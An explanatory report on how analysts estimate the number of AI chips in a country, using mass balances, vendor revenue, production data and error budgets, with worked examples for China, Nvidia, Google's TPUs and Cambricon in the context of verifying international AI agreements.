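# Error budgets and mass balances in estimates of national AI chip stocks

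## What is being counted and why the error matters

A national AI chip stock is the number of AI accelerators physically present in a country at a given date, whoever owns them. AI accelerators, usually called AI chips, are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. They often cost tens of thousands of dollars each, come from a handful of firms and fill large buildings, so they are one of the few parts of another country's AI program that a government might hope to check. Outsiders can't go round a country and count the chips, so analysts infer the number from what vendors earn and what factories can produce, and every such inference carries an error. The larger the error, the further a state's declared number of chips could be from the truth before an outside estimate showed it.

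Suppose the state declares 2 million chips, and an outside analyst is 90% sure that the true number lies between 1.3 and 3 million. The state could hold 2.8 million, and nobody could use that estimate to show that the declaration was false. Ranges this wide are common. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives 90% ranges where it can, and in most of them the top is about twice the bottom. An estimate that is too high also does damage, because it casts suspicion on a state that told the truth.

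### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip begins as a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon that is usually 300 mm across. A fabrication plant builds transistors and wiring on the wafer in layers, over hundreds of steps. A second plant then typically cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies and tests them. The die that does the computing is called the logic die. Some dies have defects, and the share that work is called the yield. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS, uses the term for this step, and engineers also apply it to later ones. If a wafer holds 60 dies and 45 work, the yield is 75%. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, so yield falls as die size increases.

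A logic die can process data faster than ordinary memory supplies it, so most leading AI chips have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, right beside the logic die. Both sit on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with very dense wiring. Joining them is called advanced packaging, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC calls its version CoWoS. One package can hold several logic dies. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, combines two with eight stacks of HBM, according to Epoch AI's comparison of Nvidia with its Chinese rival Huawei. People use "chip" for both the die and the package, and an analyst who confuses the two will get a Blackwell count wrong by a factor of two. After final tests, the package goes onto a circuit board, then into a server, and then into a data center.

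Very few firms can do any of this. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), TSMC makes the logic wafers and packages the chips for the four leading American designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD), while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the HBM. China is building its own supply chain, in which Huawei designs the Ascend series, SMIC makes logic wafers, and the memory maker CXMT has begun to produce HBM. The two chains are still far from separate, since a teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix.

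Outside estimates are possible only because of this concentration, but some inputs are more informative than others. The four American designers consumed over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies, according to Epoch AI. HBM stacks nearly always end up in AI chips, while advanced logic wafers are much more likely to end up in phones or PCs. A factory's output of advanced logic wafers is therefore of little use for estimating AI chip numbers until somebody also finds out who bought them.

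### The terms of the account

A stock is a quantity at one moment, and a flow is a quantity over a period. The AI chips in China on December 31, 2025, are a stock. The 150,000 Ascend 910C chips that Epoch AI estimates Huawei sold in the third quarter of 2025 are a flow.

A mass balance links the two by requiring that opening stock, plus what comes in, minus what goes out, equal closing stock. A country that starts the year with 1,000,000 chips, makes or imports 400,000 and scraps or exports 50,000 must end it with 1,350,000. If it declares 1,200,000, the residual is 150,000, and someone has to decide whether those chips exist or whether one of the other figures was wrong. Plutonium plants have kept the same kind of account for decades and call the residual "material unaccounted for".

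Counting chips can mislead because they differ greatly in power, so analysts often convert counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for the H100, the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPU v7 equals about 2.3 H100e, and Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed around American export controls, equals about 0.15. A million TPU v7s have about fifteen times the capacity of a million H20s. The unit is based on specifications, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy for performance in use.

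A 90% interval is a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Epoch AI estimates 541,000 chips for Nvidia's B300 in the third quarter of 2025, with a 90% interval of 461,000 to 638,000. The standard error, written σ, is the typical size of an estimate's error. When errors follow a bell curve, the 90% interval extends 1.645σ to either side, for a total width of 3.29σ. The B300 interval is 177,000 chips wide, so σ is about 54,000, or 10% of the estimate. This σ is approximate because the interval extends further above the central estimate than below it. The reliability of an interval also depends on the reasoning behind it. According to a note in the same data, the intervals for Huawei's unit counts are "relatively unprincipled" and should not be taken too literally.

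Random error differs from one measurement to the next. An analyst who guesses Nvidia's average price a little too high in one quarter and a little too low in the next makes two mistakes that partly cancel over the year. Systematic error affects many measurements in the same way, so it does not cancel. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a large systematic error in its count of Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs for its own data centers. Until March 2026, Epoch inferred the total from Amazon's deployments at one big project. When it switched to Amazon's own disclosures, the total fell from about 2.5 million chips to about 1.4 million. Adding more quarters to the old estimate would not have helped, because every quarter relied on the same inference. If Amazon had been a state that honestly declared 1.4 million chips, an inspector using the old estimate would have searched for 1.1 million chips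 that did not exist.

A systematic error can also distort the estimate of computing capacity while barely changing the chip count. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about which generations of TPU Google had been buying. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5%, and its estimate of their computing power rose by 36%.

Correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two errors move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which divides the world's chips among the companies that own them, estimates each company's Nvidia holdings as a share of all Nvidia chips. If that total is too high, the figures for any two companies will tend to be too high together, so ρ is positive. But when an analyst divides a known total between two countries, any chip wrongly given to one is missing from the other, so ρ is −1.

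How errors add up depends on whether they are correlated. If four quarterly counts each have a σ of 50,000 chips and their errors are independent, the σ of the yearly total is 100,000. If all four counts share the same error, that σ doubles to 200,000.

### How large the stocks are

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the computing power of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. Not all of it was running by then, because chips take weeks or months to install. If the lag between sale and operation is one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of the year, and if it is two quarters, 12 million were. A three-month difference in what counts as "present" therefore changes the world total by a fifth or more.

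The world's stock of AI chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales from 2022 to late 2025 and found that they grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. That figure is now out of date. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that quarterly additions had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after a surge of roughly sixfold in 2023. The older figure is higher at least partly because it includes that surge. Both figures describe the chips added each quarter, not the total stock, which about tripled in 2025. That implies additions of some 13 million H100e that year. If additions in 2026 were 2.5 times as large, the world would end the year with around 50 million. This estimate is rough, but it is consistent with the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia alone in 2026.

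The stock is growing so fast that old chips soon make up a small share of it. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips because, it argues, the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the stock. Most of the error in a national estimate therefore also comes from those two years.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* page summarizes an analysis of customs records from October 2026, which found that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. A tenth of 20 million H100e is 2 million. The share and the total probably do not cover quite the same period, so this gives only an order of magnitude, and an itemized estimate has to add up imports, domestic production and smuggled chips. Smuggling is hard to estimate because customs records are a poor guide to goods that cross a border in secret. Epoch AI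 leaves smuggled chips out of its ownership figures for China, and the separate estimates by Epoch AI and others have wide, overlapping intervals. Domestic production is smaller than its political importance might suggest. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100e, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

If China's stock of AI chips is estimated at 2 million H100e but could be 50% higher, the additional 1 million would be enough to supply a leading AI developer. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI ran all its research, training and services at the end of 2025 on about 1.7 million H100e (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), and a laboratory with 1 million could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at once.

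### What a national count would be for

Whether an error of that size is acceptable depends on the agreement. Three kinds of agreement would need some kind of national count: a cap on the stock, a freeze on production, and a declaration of data centers. For each, the tolerable error is a little less than the smallest breach the other side would mind.

A cap limits how much a country may hold. If the cap is 2 million H100e and the outside estimate has a σ of 200,000, which would be good by present standards, the 90% interval extends about 330,000 to either side. A state could then exceed the cap by nearly that much while the permitted figure stayed inside the interval. An excess of that size is more than half of what SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in Epoch AI's comparison, was using at the end of 2025. How serious this is depends on the cap's purpose. If the cap preserves a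 lead like the present one, in which the United States has about seven times China's computing power, a hidden 30% on the smaller side reduces the ratio to between five and six but does not change the ranking. If two rivals have agreed on equal caps, a hidden 30% is a real advantage. Another drawback of a cap is that the stock is the sum of all past flows, so an estimate of it still contains every old systematic error.

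A production freeze limits the flow of new chips, so errors in the opening stock matter less. An analyst who overstates the opening stock by 300,000 chips will overstate the closing stock by the same amount, and the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. But the freeze allows no production, so even a small amount violates it. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is about 220,000 H100e a quarter. A secret production line with a tenth of that capacity would add 22,000 a quarter, or about 1% of a stock of 2 million, and no estimate of the stock is precise enough to detect that change. Inspectors would do better to monitor wafers, HBM and packaging lines than to count chips in data centers. They would also need to allow for chips finished before the freeze. With a lag of one or two quarters between sale and operation, new machines would keep starting up for months without any violation.

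A count needs to be most accurate when it is used to check a state's declaration of its data centers. The state lists its sites and the chips in each, and an outside estimate is used to check that the list is complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, divides verification into checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second task includes showing that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. The activity they want to oversee starts at thousands of chips running for several months. Five thousand H100s are 0.25% of a stock of 2 million, far too small a share for an estimate from revenue or wafers to resolve. Even a hidden site of 300,000 H100e, about the size of the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis,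 would be 15% of that stock, which is too little to detect when the estimate's interval spans a factor of two. A national count can still limit how many chips could be missing in total, but finding a single hidden site requires other methods. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

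## Drawing up the balance: boundaries, units and timing

For the AI chips of a whole country, the mass balance is:

closing stock = opening stock + domestic output + legal imports + smuggled imports − exports − retired chips

An analyst's decisions about which chips belong in each term can change the estimate as much as any measurement error. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article in a newsletter on China and technology, gives a total of 2.8 million H100e, more than a third of it outside China. The table assigns the article's figures to the equation's terms.

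| Term | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | none (the count starts in 2020) | |
| Domestic output | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Exports | no entry | |
| Retired chips | no entry | |
| **Stock inside China** | **about 1.8 million** | |
| Computing rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
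| **Total available to Chinese users** | **about 2.8 million** | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The stock inside China is about 9% of the world total of 20 million H100e. With rented computing included, the share rises to 14%.

### Which chips belong in which term

ChinaTalk's count needs no opening stock because it starts with Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, when demand for AI chips was low. Inspectors under a new agreement would need an opening stock that covered all the chips the country had already accumulated, and any errors in that estimate would carry over into their balance.

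Domestic output should include only finished packages that work. This matters in China because much of its current production still depends on a stockpile of logic dies from TSMC, as ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out. An analyst who enters those dies as imports and the finished chips as output will count the same chips twice. Huawei accounts for about 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e of domestic output, and nine smaller designers for the rest. ChinaTalk leaves out a few other designers that have shipped at least 10,000 chips each, because it could not find their chips' specifications.

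Legal imports are the best-documented term, since Nvidia and AMD are public companies and report their sales. The import figure excludes pending orders for Nvidia's H200, which could make it much larger. The evidence on smuggling is much weaker. ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate rests on simulations, and the top of its range is seven times the bottom.

Omitting exports amounts to assuming that there were none. ChinaTalk also makes no deduction for chips that have burnt out, which can only make the stock look too large. China legally bought about 218,000 H100e of chips before the American controls of October 2023. If all of them had failed, the stock inside China would be 12% smaller. In an agreement, "retired" should mean destroyed, because an unplugged chip is still in the country and can go back into a server.

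The border needs a definition too. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, an early count by a think tank under the industry ministry, left out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. If a declaration does the same but an outside analyst counts shipments to Hong Kong as imports into China, chips in Hong Kong will look undeclared.

Whether to count computing rented abroad matters more than any other choice of boundary. At 1,026,000 H100e, it is the largest entry in ChinaTalk's account. Most of it comes from projects in Southeast Asia, and the biggest unknown is the size of a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. Including these chips makes sense if the question is what Chinese companies can train or run. ChinaTalk's companion estimate, which reaches nearly the same total, has to include them because it starts from the computing that Chinese models need, regardless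 of where the chips are.

A national stock should exclude computing rented abroad. The chips in Johor belong in Malaysia's balance because they are physically there, and entering them in China's as well would count them twice. The Malaysian government or the cloud company could also cut off access to them, which no outsider can do to a data center in China. However, a country under a cap could keep growing by renting. If the agreement is meant to limit what a country can do with AI, it needs a separate account for rented computing. Smuggling a server from Johor to Shenzhen raises the stock inside China but doesn't change the total available to Chinese users.

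### When a chip enters the account

All the terms in the balance should end on the same date, but they rarely do. ChinaTalk's smuggling figure runs to the end of 2025, while its figures for three small Chinese designers stop around June. This mismatch matters little because the three total only 28,000 H100e. Much larger gaps arise when comparing factory output with sales.

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafers about 10 weeks before the finished chip goes to a customer, and that packaging, which uses up the HBM, begins about 8 weeks before. The true lag varies between 8 and 14 weeks for logic and between 6 and 10 weeks for packaging. A quarter has 13 weeks, so if sales are even, the chips sold in the first 10 weeks came from wafers finished in the previous quarter. Epoch AI therefore assigns 10/13 of the logic wafers, or 77%, to the previous quarter. It assigns two-thirds of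 the packaging and HBM to that quarter.

When production is growing, the lag between packaging and delivery makes some chips appear to be missing. Epoch AI's figures for Amazon's Trainium2 are 210,000, 250,000, 290,000 and 335,000 chips in the four quarters of 2025, with a projection of 390,000 for the first quarter of 2026. With a two-month lag, TSMC would have packaged a third of the 335,000 and two-thirds of the 390,000 in the last quarter of 2025, or about 372,000 chips. Comparing that total with the 335,000 delivered in the same quarter would leave about 37,000 chips apparently unaccounted for.

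Using annual totals does not solve the problem. By the same arithmetic, about 1,205,000 chips entered packaging in 2025 and 1,085,000 reached Amazon, a gap of 120,000. Those chips are in the pipeline, which grew from 140,000 at the start of the year to 260,000 at the end. Shifting the packaging data by two months removes most of the gap, but only if the assumed lag is right. If packaging starts 10 weeks before delivery, about 18,000 chips will still seem to be missing.

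Finished chips can also sit in a warehouse, and no standard lag corrects for that. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s in inventory at the end of 2025, probably to sell to Chinese customers once Washington approved the exports. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so this inventory had nearly two-fifths as much computing power as all the AI chips in China. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia completed 45% of the H200s, or 315,000, in the third quarter. An inspector who knew that TSMC had packaged them but could find no buyer might well suspect large-scale smuggling.

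When the United States restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia was left with 600,000 to 700,000 of the chips that it could not sell. ChinaTalk estimates that China had bought about 1.5 million. An analyst who assumed that every H20 had gone to China would have overstated the number there by at least 40%.

Unsold chips need a separate line in the balance of the country where they are held. Company accounts can supply the figure, but not always for the date of the balance. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate of production in late 2025 may include some from January 2026.

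### Chip counts and computing capacity

An analyst can draw up the balance in chips or in H100e, as long as every term uses the same unit, but the choice changes each term's share of the total. ChinaTalk estimates that China has legally imported about 2 million chips and produced about 2.4 million. Smuggled chips number between 265,000 and 452,000, depending on how many of those that entered in 2025 were Nvidia B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100e. They therefore make up less than a tenth of the chips in China but a quarter of the computing power, so an inspector who only counted chips would find a state's declaration nearly right even if it left out every smuggled chip.

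The errors also differ, because a figure in H100e depends on the mix of models and the conversion factors as well as the number of chips. ChinaTalk attributes the width of its domestic range mainly to conversion factors, especially Huawei's, and only partly to unit counts. It values each of Huawei's 650,000 Ascend 910C chips at about 0.77 H100e. An error in that factor is systematic. Lowering it by 10% reduces the stock by 50,000 H100e, even though the number of chips stays the same.

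Even a correct conversion to H100 equivalents (H100e) can miss differences in memory speed. The H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, but it has unusually fast memory. A chip running a finished model for users often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating, and ChinaTalk argues that the H20 may be better than an H100 at this work. Counting each H20 as one H100 would by itself raise the stock inside China from 1.8 million to 3.1 million H100e. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares chips on memory bandwidth as well as processing performance.

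Measuring in H100e can overstate how useful a stock of weak chips is for training large models. ChinaTalk compares two hypothetical countries that each have 2 million H100e, one with 1.55 million chips and the other with about 7 million. It argues that only the first could train the next generation of leading models, because the second would lose too much time moving data between chips. H100e also undervalues the newest chips, because it is based on 8-bit arithmetic and Nvidia's Blackwell can work with 4-bit numbers at about twice the speed. Keeping the count by chip model and converting only at the end is safer, because an analyst can then correct a conversion factor without redoing the count.

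### Why China's official figures do not settle the matter

China publishes a national figure for what it calls intelligent computing power. The figure was 1.59 million petaflops, or 1,590 exaflops, at the end of 2025, according to *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026), a Xinhua article on the National Data Administration's annual report. One exaflops is a billion billion operations per second. The industry ministry announced 1,882 exaflops for the end of March 2026, as reported in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The figure was 2,592 exaflops by the end of September, according to *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026).

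These figures mean little without a number format, which is the length of the numbers used in each operation. Halving that length roughly doubles an AI chip's speed. The annual report specifies FP16, or 16-bit numbers, but an English account of it, CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), omits the format. The ministry's March figure also appeared in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph without one.

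An H100 performs about one petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, so 1,590 exaflops is about 1.6 million H100e. If the figure were for 8-bit arithmetic, it would equal 0.8 million H100e. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an H100 performs about 0.067 petaflops, so 1,590 exaflops would take nearly 24 million of them, more than the world's stock at the time. Data sheets can add another factor of two, because many quote a peak speed that the chip reaches only when half the numbers are zeros.

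The 32-bit reading is more plausible than it sounds, because Chinese officials used that format until recently. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) put the country's total computing power at the end of 2024 at 280 exaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, of which 90 were for AI, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Six months later the AI figure was 788, according to *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025). A ninefold increase in half a year is hardly possible, and the most likely explanation is a switch to 16-bit arithmetic. Another Xinhua report, *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026), supports this. It gives 2,185 exaflops in FP16 for June 2026 and growth of 177% over the year, which is correct only if the ministry also treats the earlier 788 as FP16.

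Comparing computing figures that use different number formats can make a country appear to have hidden capacity. A South China Morning Post article, republished by The Star as *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), compared the 1,882 exaflops with China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that uses a more demanding number format. According to the article, the figure would be between 120 and 230 exaflops in that format. Much of the remaining gap exists because China has stopped submitting its most advanced machines to the list.

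The official figure's coverage is just as unclear. If the figure is in FP16 terms, its 1.6 million H100e for the end of 2025 looks close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million. If it includes smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's estimate is about 200,000 higher. If it excludes them, it should be compared with legal imports and domestic output alone, which total about 1.36 million, and the official figure is about 240,000 higher. Nobody can tell whether chips are missing from the declaration without knowing which comparison is right.

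The definition has other gaps of similar size. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that a national monitoring platform had connected only about 72% of the capacity by March 2026, so figures for the rest presumably come from operators' reports or estimates. An older definition from the Beijing Municipal Government groups graphics and signal processing with AI. The annual report counts racks in facilities that are in use, but it is unclear whether its capacity figure also excludes chips in storage. The date matters too, because the official figure grew by about 295,000 H100e in the first quarter of 2026, more than either of the two gaps.

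A declaration that can be checked against a balance would list the number of chips of each model and state the date, the territory and whether chips in storage are included. Inspectors could then convert the list into any format and compare it model by model with their own estimate.

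## From vendor revenue to chip counts

Few vendors publish how many AI chips they sell, but listed companies have to publish their revenue, which can be divided by the average chip price to estimate the number sold. Epoch AI uses this method for Nvidia, AMD, Google's TPU and the Chinese designer Cambricon. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how much guesswork is needed to get from the published revenue to the price of one chip.

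### Nvidia

The calculation starts with Nvidia's "compute" revenue, which is its data center revenue excluding networking equipment. According to Epoch AI, this was $38.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024, $102.3 billion in the next, and $111.0 billion in the first three quarters of the year after that. A little of it comes from software and cloud services, so Epoch AI counts only 95% to 99% as hardware. Epoch AI then splits the hardware revenue among chip models, mostly using Nvidia executives' remarks when presenting results, and divides each model's revenue by its average price.

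The quarter from February to April 2025 makes a good example because Nvidia reported it in unusual detail. Compute revenue was about $34 billion, or $33 billion after deducting 3% for software and cloud. The H20, the weaker chip for China, brought in $4.6 billion. Blackwell chips made up nearly 70% of compute revenue, and the table lists the rest as H100 and H200 revenue. It uses the price of the GB200, the version of the B200 that Nvidia sells with its own central processors, for all Blackwell chips. The price ranges are Epoch AI's, and each central count uses the geometric mean of the range.

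| Chip | Revenue | Price per chip | Central count | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $10,000 to $13,000 | 404,000 | 354,000 to 460,000 |
| GB200 | $23.1 billion | $33,000 to $42,000 | 620,000 | 550,000 to 700,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.3 billion | $22,000 to $30,000 | 206,000 | 177,000 to 241,000 |
| **Total** | **$33.0 billion** | | **1.23 million** | **1.08 to 1.40 million** |

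The range for the total assumes that all three prices are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range narrows to roughly 1.13 to 1.33 million. The correct width is probably between these two, because some pricing mistakes affect every model.

The most important of these concerns servers. Nvidia sells some chips on their own and others inside complete servers, and its compute revenue includes the other server parts. In one breakdown cited by Epoch AI, a server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the eight chips alone. But Nvidia seems to sell only a minority of its chips this way, and another estimate, from 2023, implies that the other parts made up less than 10% of its data center revenue. Epoch AI uses wider price ranges instead of modeling these parts separately.

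The GB200 shows how much judgment goes into a price range. Most of these chips come in racks of 72, which analysts price at $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip. Part of that money pays for networking, which Nvidia reports separately, and part goes to other companies that assemble the racks. Epoch AI settled on $35,000 to $40,000 per chip, then widened the range to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled". Its count of Blackwells up to October 2025 was about 15% below the number Nvidia's chief executive gave.

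Product mix matters less in this quarter, because Nvidia described it fairly precisely. If Blackwell's share was 65% instead of 70%, with the H100 and H200 making up the difference, the total would be about 20,000 chips higher, but computing power would be about 47,000 H100e lower, a drop of less than 3%. There is less evidence for other quarters. For the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia said only that sales of the B300, the successor to the B200, were in the "tens of billions", which Epoch AI took to mean perhaps half of Blackwell revenue.

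Revenue is the firmest input, but analysts have less to work with than they did a year ago. Nvidia's quarterly accounts, unlike its annual ones, are unaudited. On December 4, 2026, the company announced that weaknesses in its internal controls would delay its filing for the October quarter, and that investors should no longer rely on its earlier assessments of those controls or on the related opinion from its auditor, PwC, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission is also reportedly investigating Nvidia's accounting, though Estrada (2026), in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia’s SEC probe puts CFO Colette*, notes that the exact focus is unclear. Neither development shows that the revenue figures are wrong, and a 5% correction would change the chip count by only 5%, which is less than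 the uncertainty about the GB200's price.

Since early 2026, Nvidia's main revenue table has divided data center revenue by type of customer instead of separating compute from networking, so analysts can no longer look up compute revenue there. Compute's share varied between 82% and 89% in the preceding three fiscal years, according to Epoch AI's figures. If the share stayed in that range, compute revenue was between $88 billion and $95 billion of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter to October 2026.

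### Google's TPU

For Google's TPUs, the method has to start with a supplier's accounts, because Google does not sell TPUs the way Nvidia sells its chips. Google designs the chip in outline, and Broadcom completes the design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Broadcom's reported revenue from AI semiconductors was almost exactly $20 billion in 2025. Its executives have said that custom accelerators account for 65% to 70% of this and networking chips for the rest.

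Google is the largest of several customers for these accelerators, but Broadcom doesn't publish Google's share. For 2024, Epoch AI could subtract the $987 million that Meta spent with Broadcom, a figure that became public only because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. For 2025, it relied on analysts' estimates and the growth of Google's capital spending, which together suggest that Google paid $11 billion to $13 billion.

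The price of a TPU is not public either, so Epoch AI builds it up from the cost of production. It adds together the logic die, the HBM, the packaging, and the circuit board and testing, and then allows for Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI considers margins from 50% to 65% plausible, based on executives' hints and one bank's estimate of 55%. Price equals cost divided by one minus the margin, so the price is 2 times the cost at a 50% margin and almost 2.9 times at 65%.

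The next table follows the chain for 2025, assuming for simplicity that Google bought only the TPU v6e. Google's share of 85% to 90% is a round figure based on the analysts' estimates. The last column divides the top of the accumulated range by the bottom, assuming all the errors go in the same direction.

| Step | Range | Top ÷ bottom, this step | Top ÷ bottom so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's AI revenue | $20 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 |
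| Share from custom accelerators | 65% to 70% | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Google's share of those | 85% to 90% | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| Production cost of a v6e | $1,600 to $1,900 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| Broadcom's margin | 50% to 65% | 1.43 | 1.93 |

The result is between 2.0 and 3.9 million chips. If the errors are independent, the range is about 2.3 to 3.5 million, and the top is 1.5 times the bottom. For the GB200, where analysts have some direct evidence of the price, the same ratio is less than 1.3. Most of the difference comes from the margin, and an error in it is systematic, since Epoch AI applies much the same margin to every recent generation of TPU.

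Google buys several models at once, and their prices differ far more than those of Nvidia's flagship chips. At Epoch AI's median prices, $12 billion buys 2.9 million v6e chips at $4,100, 2 million v5p chips at $6,000, or 1 million v7 chips at $12,000. Google and the press reveal little about the mix, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts, and it had to revise its assumption about the mix in January 2026. Outside price estimates sometimes differ too. One research firm put the v7 at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money.

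### Splitting world sales by country

Revenue works well for estimating the world total because every chip that Nvidia sells appears in it once, whoever the buyer is. A national estimate also requires knowing where each chip went, which vendors' accounts are not designed to show.

Nvidia used to break down its revenue by billing location. It attributed $10.156 billion, or 22% of its revenue for the quarter to July 2025, to Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing* (2026). Its next filing used the location of the customer's headquarters instead and no longer listed Singapore. Nvidia has since published the July 2025 quarter on the new basis, with a total of $0.96 billion for all countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China. At least $9.2 billion of the sales billed to Singapore must therefore have been to companies with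 headquarters elsewhere.

Neither reporting basis shows where the chips are. Nvidia's Singapore business took in $104 billion from outside customers in 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026). That is nearly half of the $215.9 billion that Nvidia (2026) reported for its whole fiscal year, but Singapore plainly doesn't hold half of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's reporting change still removed a clue, and it has added to questions about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer suspected of evading American export controls, according to Rogelberg's *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year* (2026). Epoch AI cites an allegation that Megaspeed's data centers held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had ordered.

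Customers' headquarters can be just as misleading about where chips end up. According to Nvidia, revenue from customers based in Taiwan rose from $12.0 billion in the quarter to April 2026 to $27.0 billion in the next, but many of these customers are manufacturers that build servers for other companies. In its last annual report, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data center revenue from Taiwanese customers came from end customers in the United States and Europe. If the same share held in the July 2026 quarter, roughly $6.5 billion of sales went to buyers in places Nvidia did not name. After a deduction for networking, that would buy up to 130,000 GB300s at 2025 prices, or more than 300,000 H100e. Most of these chips presumably went to legitimate buyers in Asia, but their total computing power, from one revenue line in one quarter, equals about a sixth of China's estimated stock.

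Nvidia's revenue line for China is also a poor guide to how many chips went there. Customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong accounted for $7.88 billion in the July 2026 quarter. If all of that had been spent on H200s at Epoch AI's 2025 price, China would have received about 300,000 of them. But Nvidia also states that shipments of its Hopper data center chips (the generation that includes the H200) to China came to less than 1% of data center revenue. That is under $0.9 billion, or at most about 35,000 chips. The rest of the revenue could include gaming chips, networking equipment, or servers that Chinese companies bought for use abroad, but the filing doesn't break it down. In the previous quarter, Nvidia reported $4.55 billion from customers based in China and no Hopper shipments there.

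Chips made for a single market are easier to locate from revenue. Nvidia disclosed $4.6 billion of H20 sales, or 354,000 to 460,000 chips, and an analyst could place nearly all of them in China without billing addresses. However, Nvidia sold about $500 million of H20s to a customer outside China in the last quarter it sold the chip. Revenue also excludes the H20s left in Nvidia's warehouses, because the company records a sale only on delivery. The H800 and A800, two earlier chips for China, are harder to count because Nvidia never published their revenue. Epoch AI infers their numbers from Nvidia's total sales to China, so the count can't be used to check those sales. The H200 is harder still to locate because Nvidia sells the same chip worldwide, and the number that went to China is known only from Nvidia's own statement.

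Smuggled chips are already counted in the world total, but under the wrong country. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025, compared with a median estimate of 400,000 through official channels since 2022.

Nvidia's disclosures are more useful for dividing chips among owners than among countries. The company regularly states that its largest cloud customers account for about half of data center revenue, and that share appears to include purchases through server makers. Epoch AI adds 3% to 6% to these customers' chip counts because the customers pay lower prices than other buyers. But a chip that Microsoft owns could be in any country where Microsoft has a data center.

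### Cambricon

An analyst hardly needs prices to estimate how many chips Cambricon sells. The Beijing chip designer is listed in Shanghai and states in its annual report for 2025 that it made 127,673 units and sold 117,436. The main difficulty is that these figures also include edge chips, which are small chips for devices outside data centers. Epoch AI estimates that edge chips sold for about 471 yuan each in 2024. Dividing the 3.39 million yuan of edge revenue for 2025 by that price gives about 7,200 edge chips, which leaves 110,232 sold units of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main AI chip.

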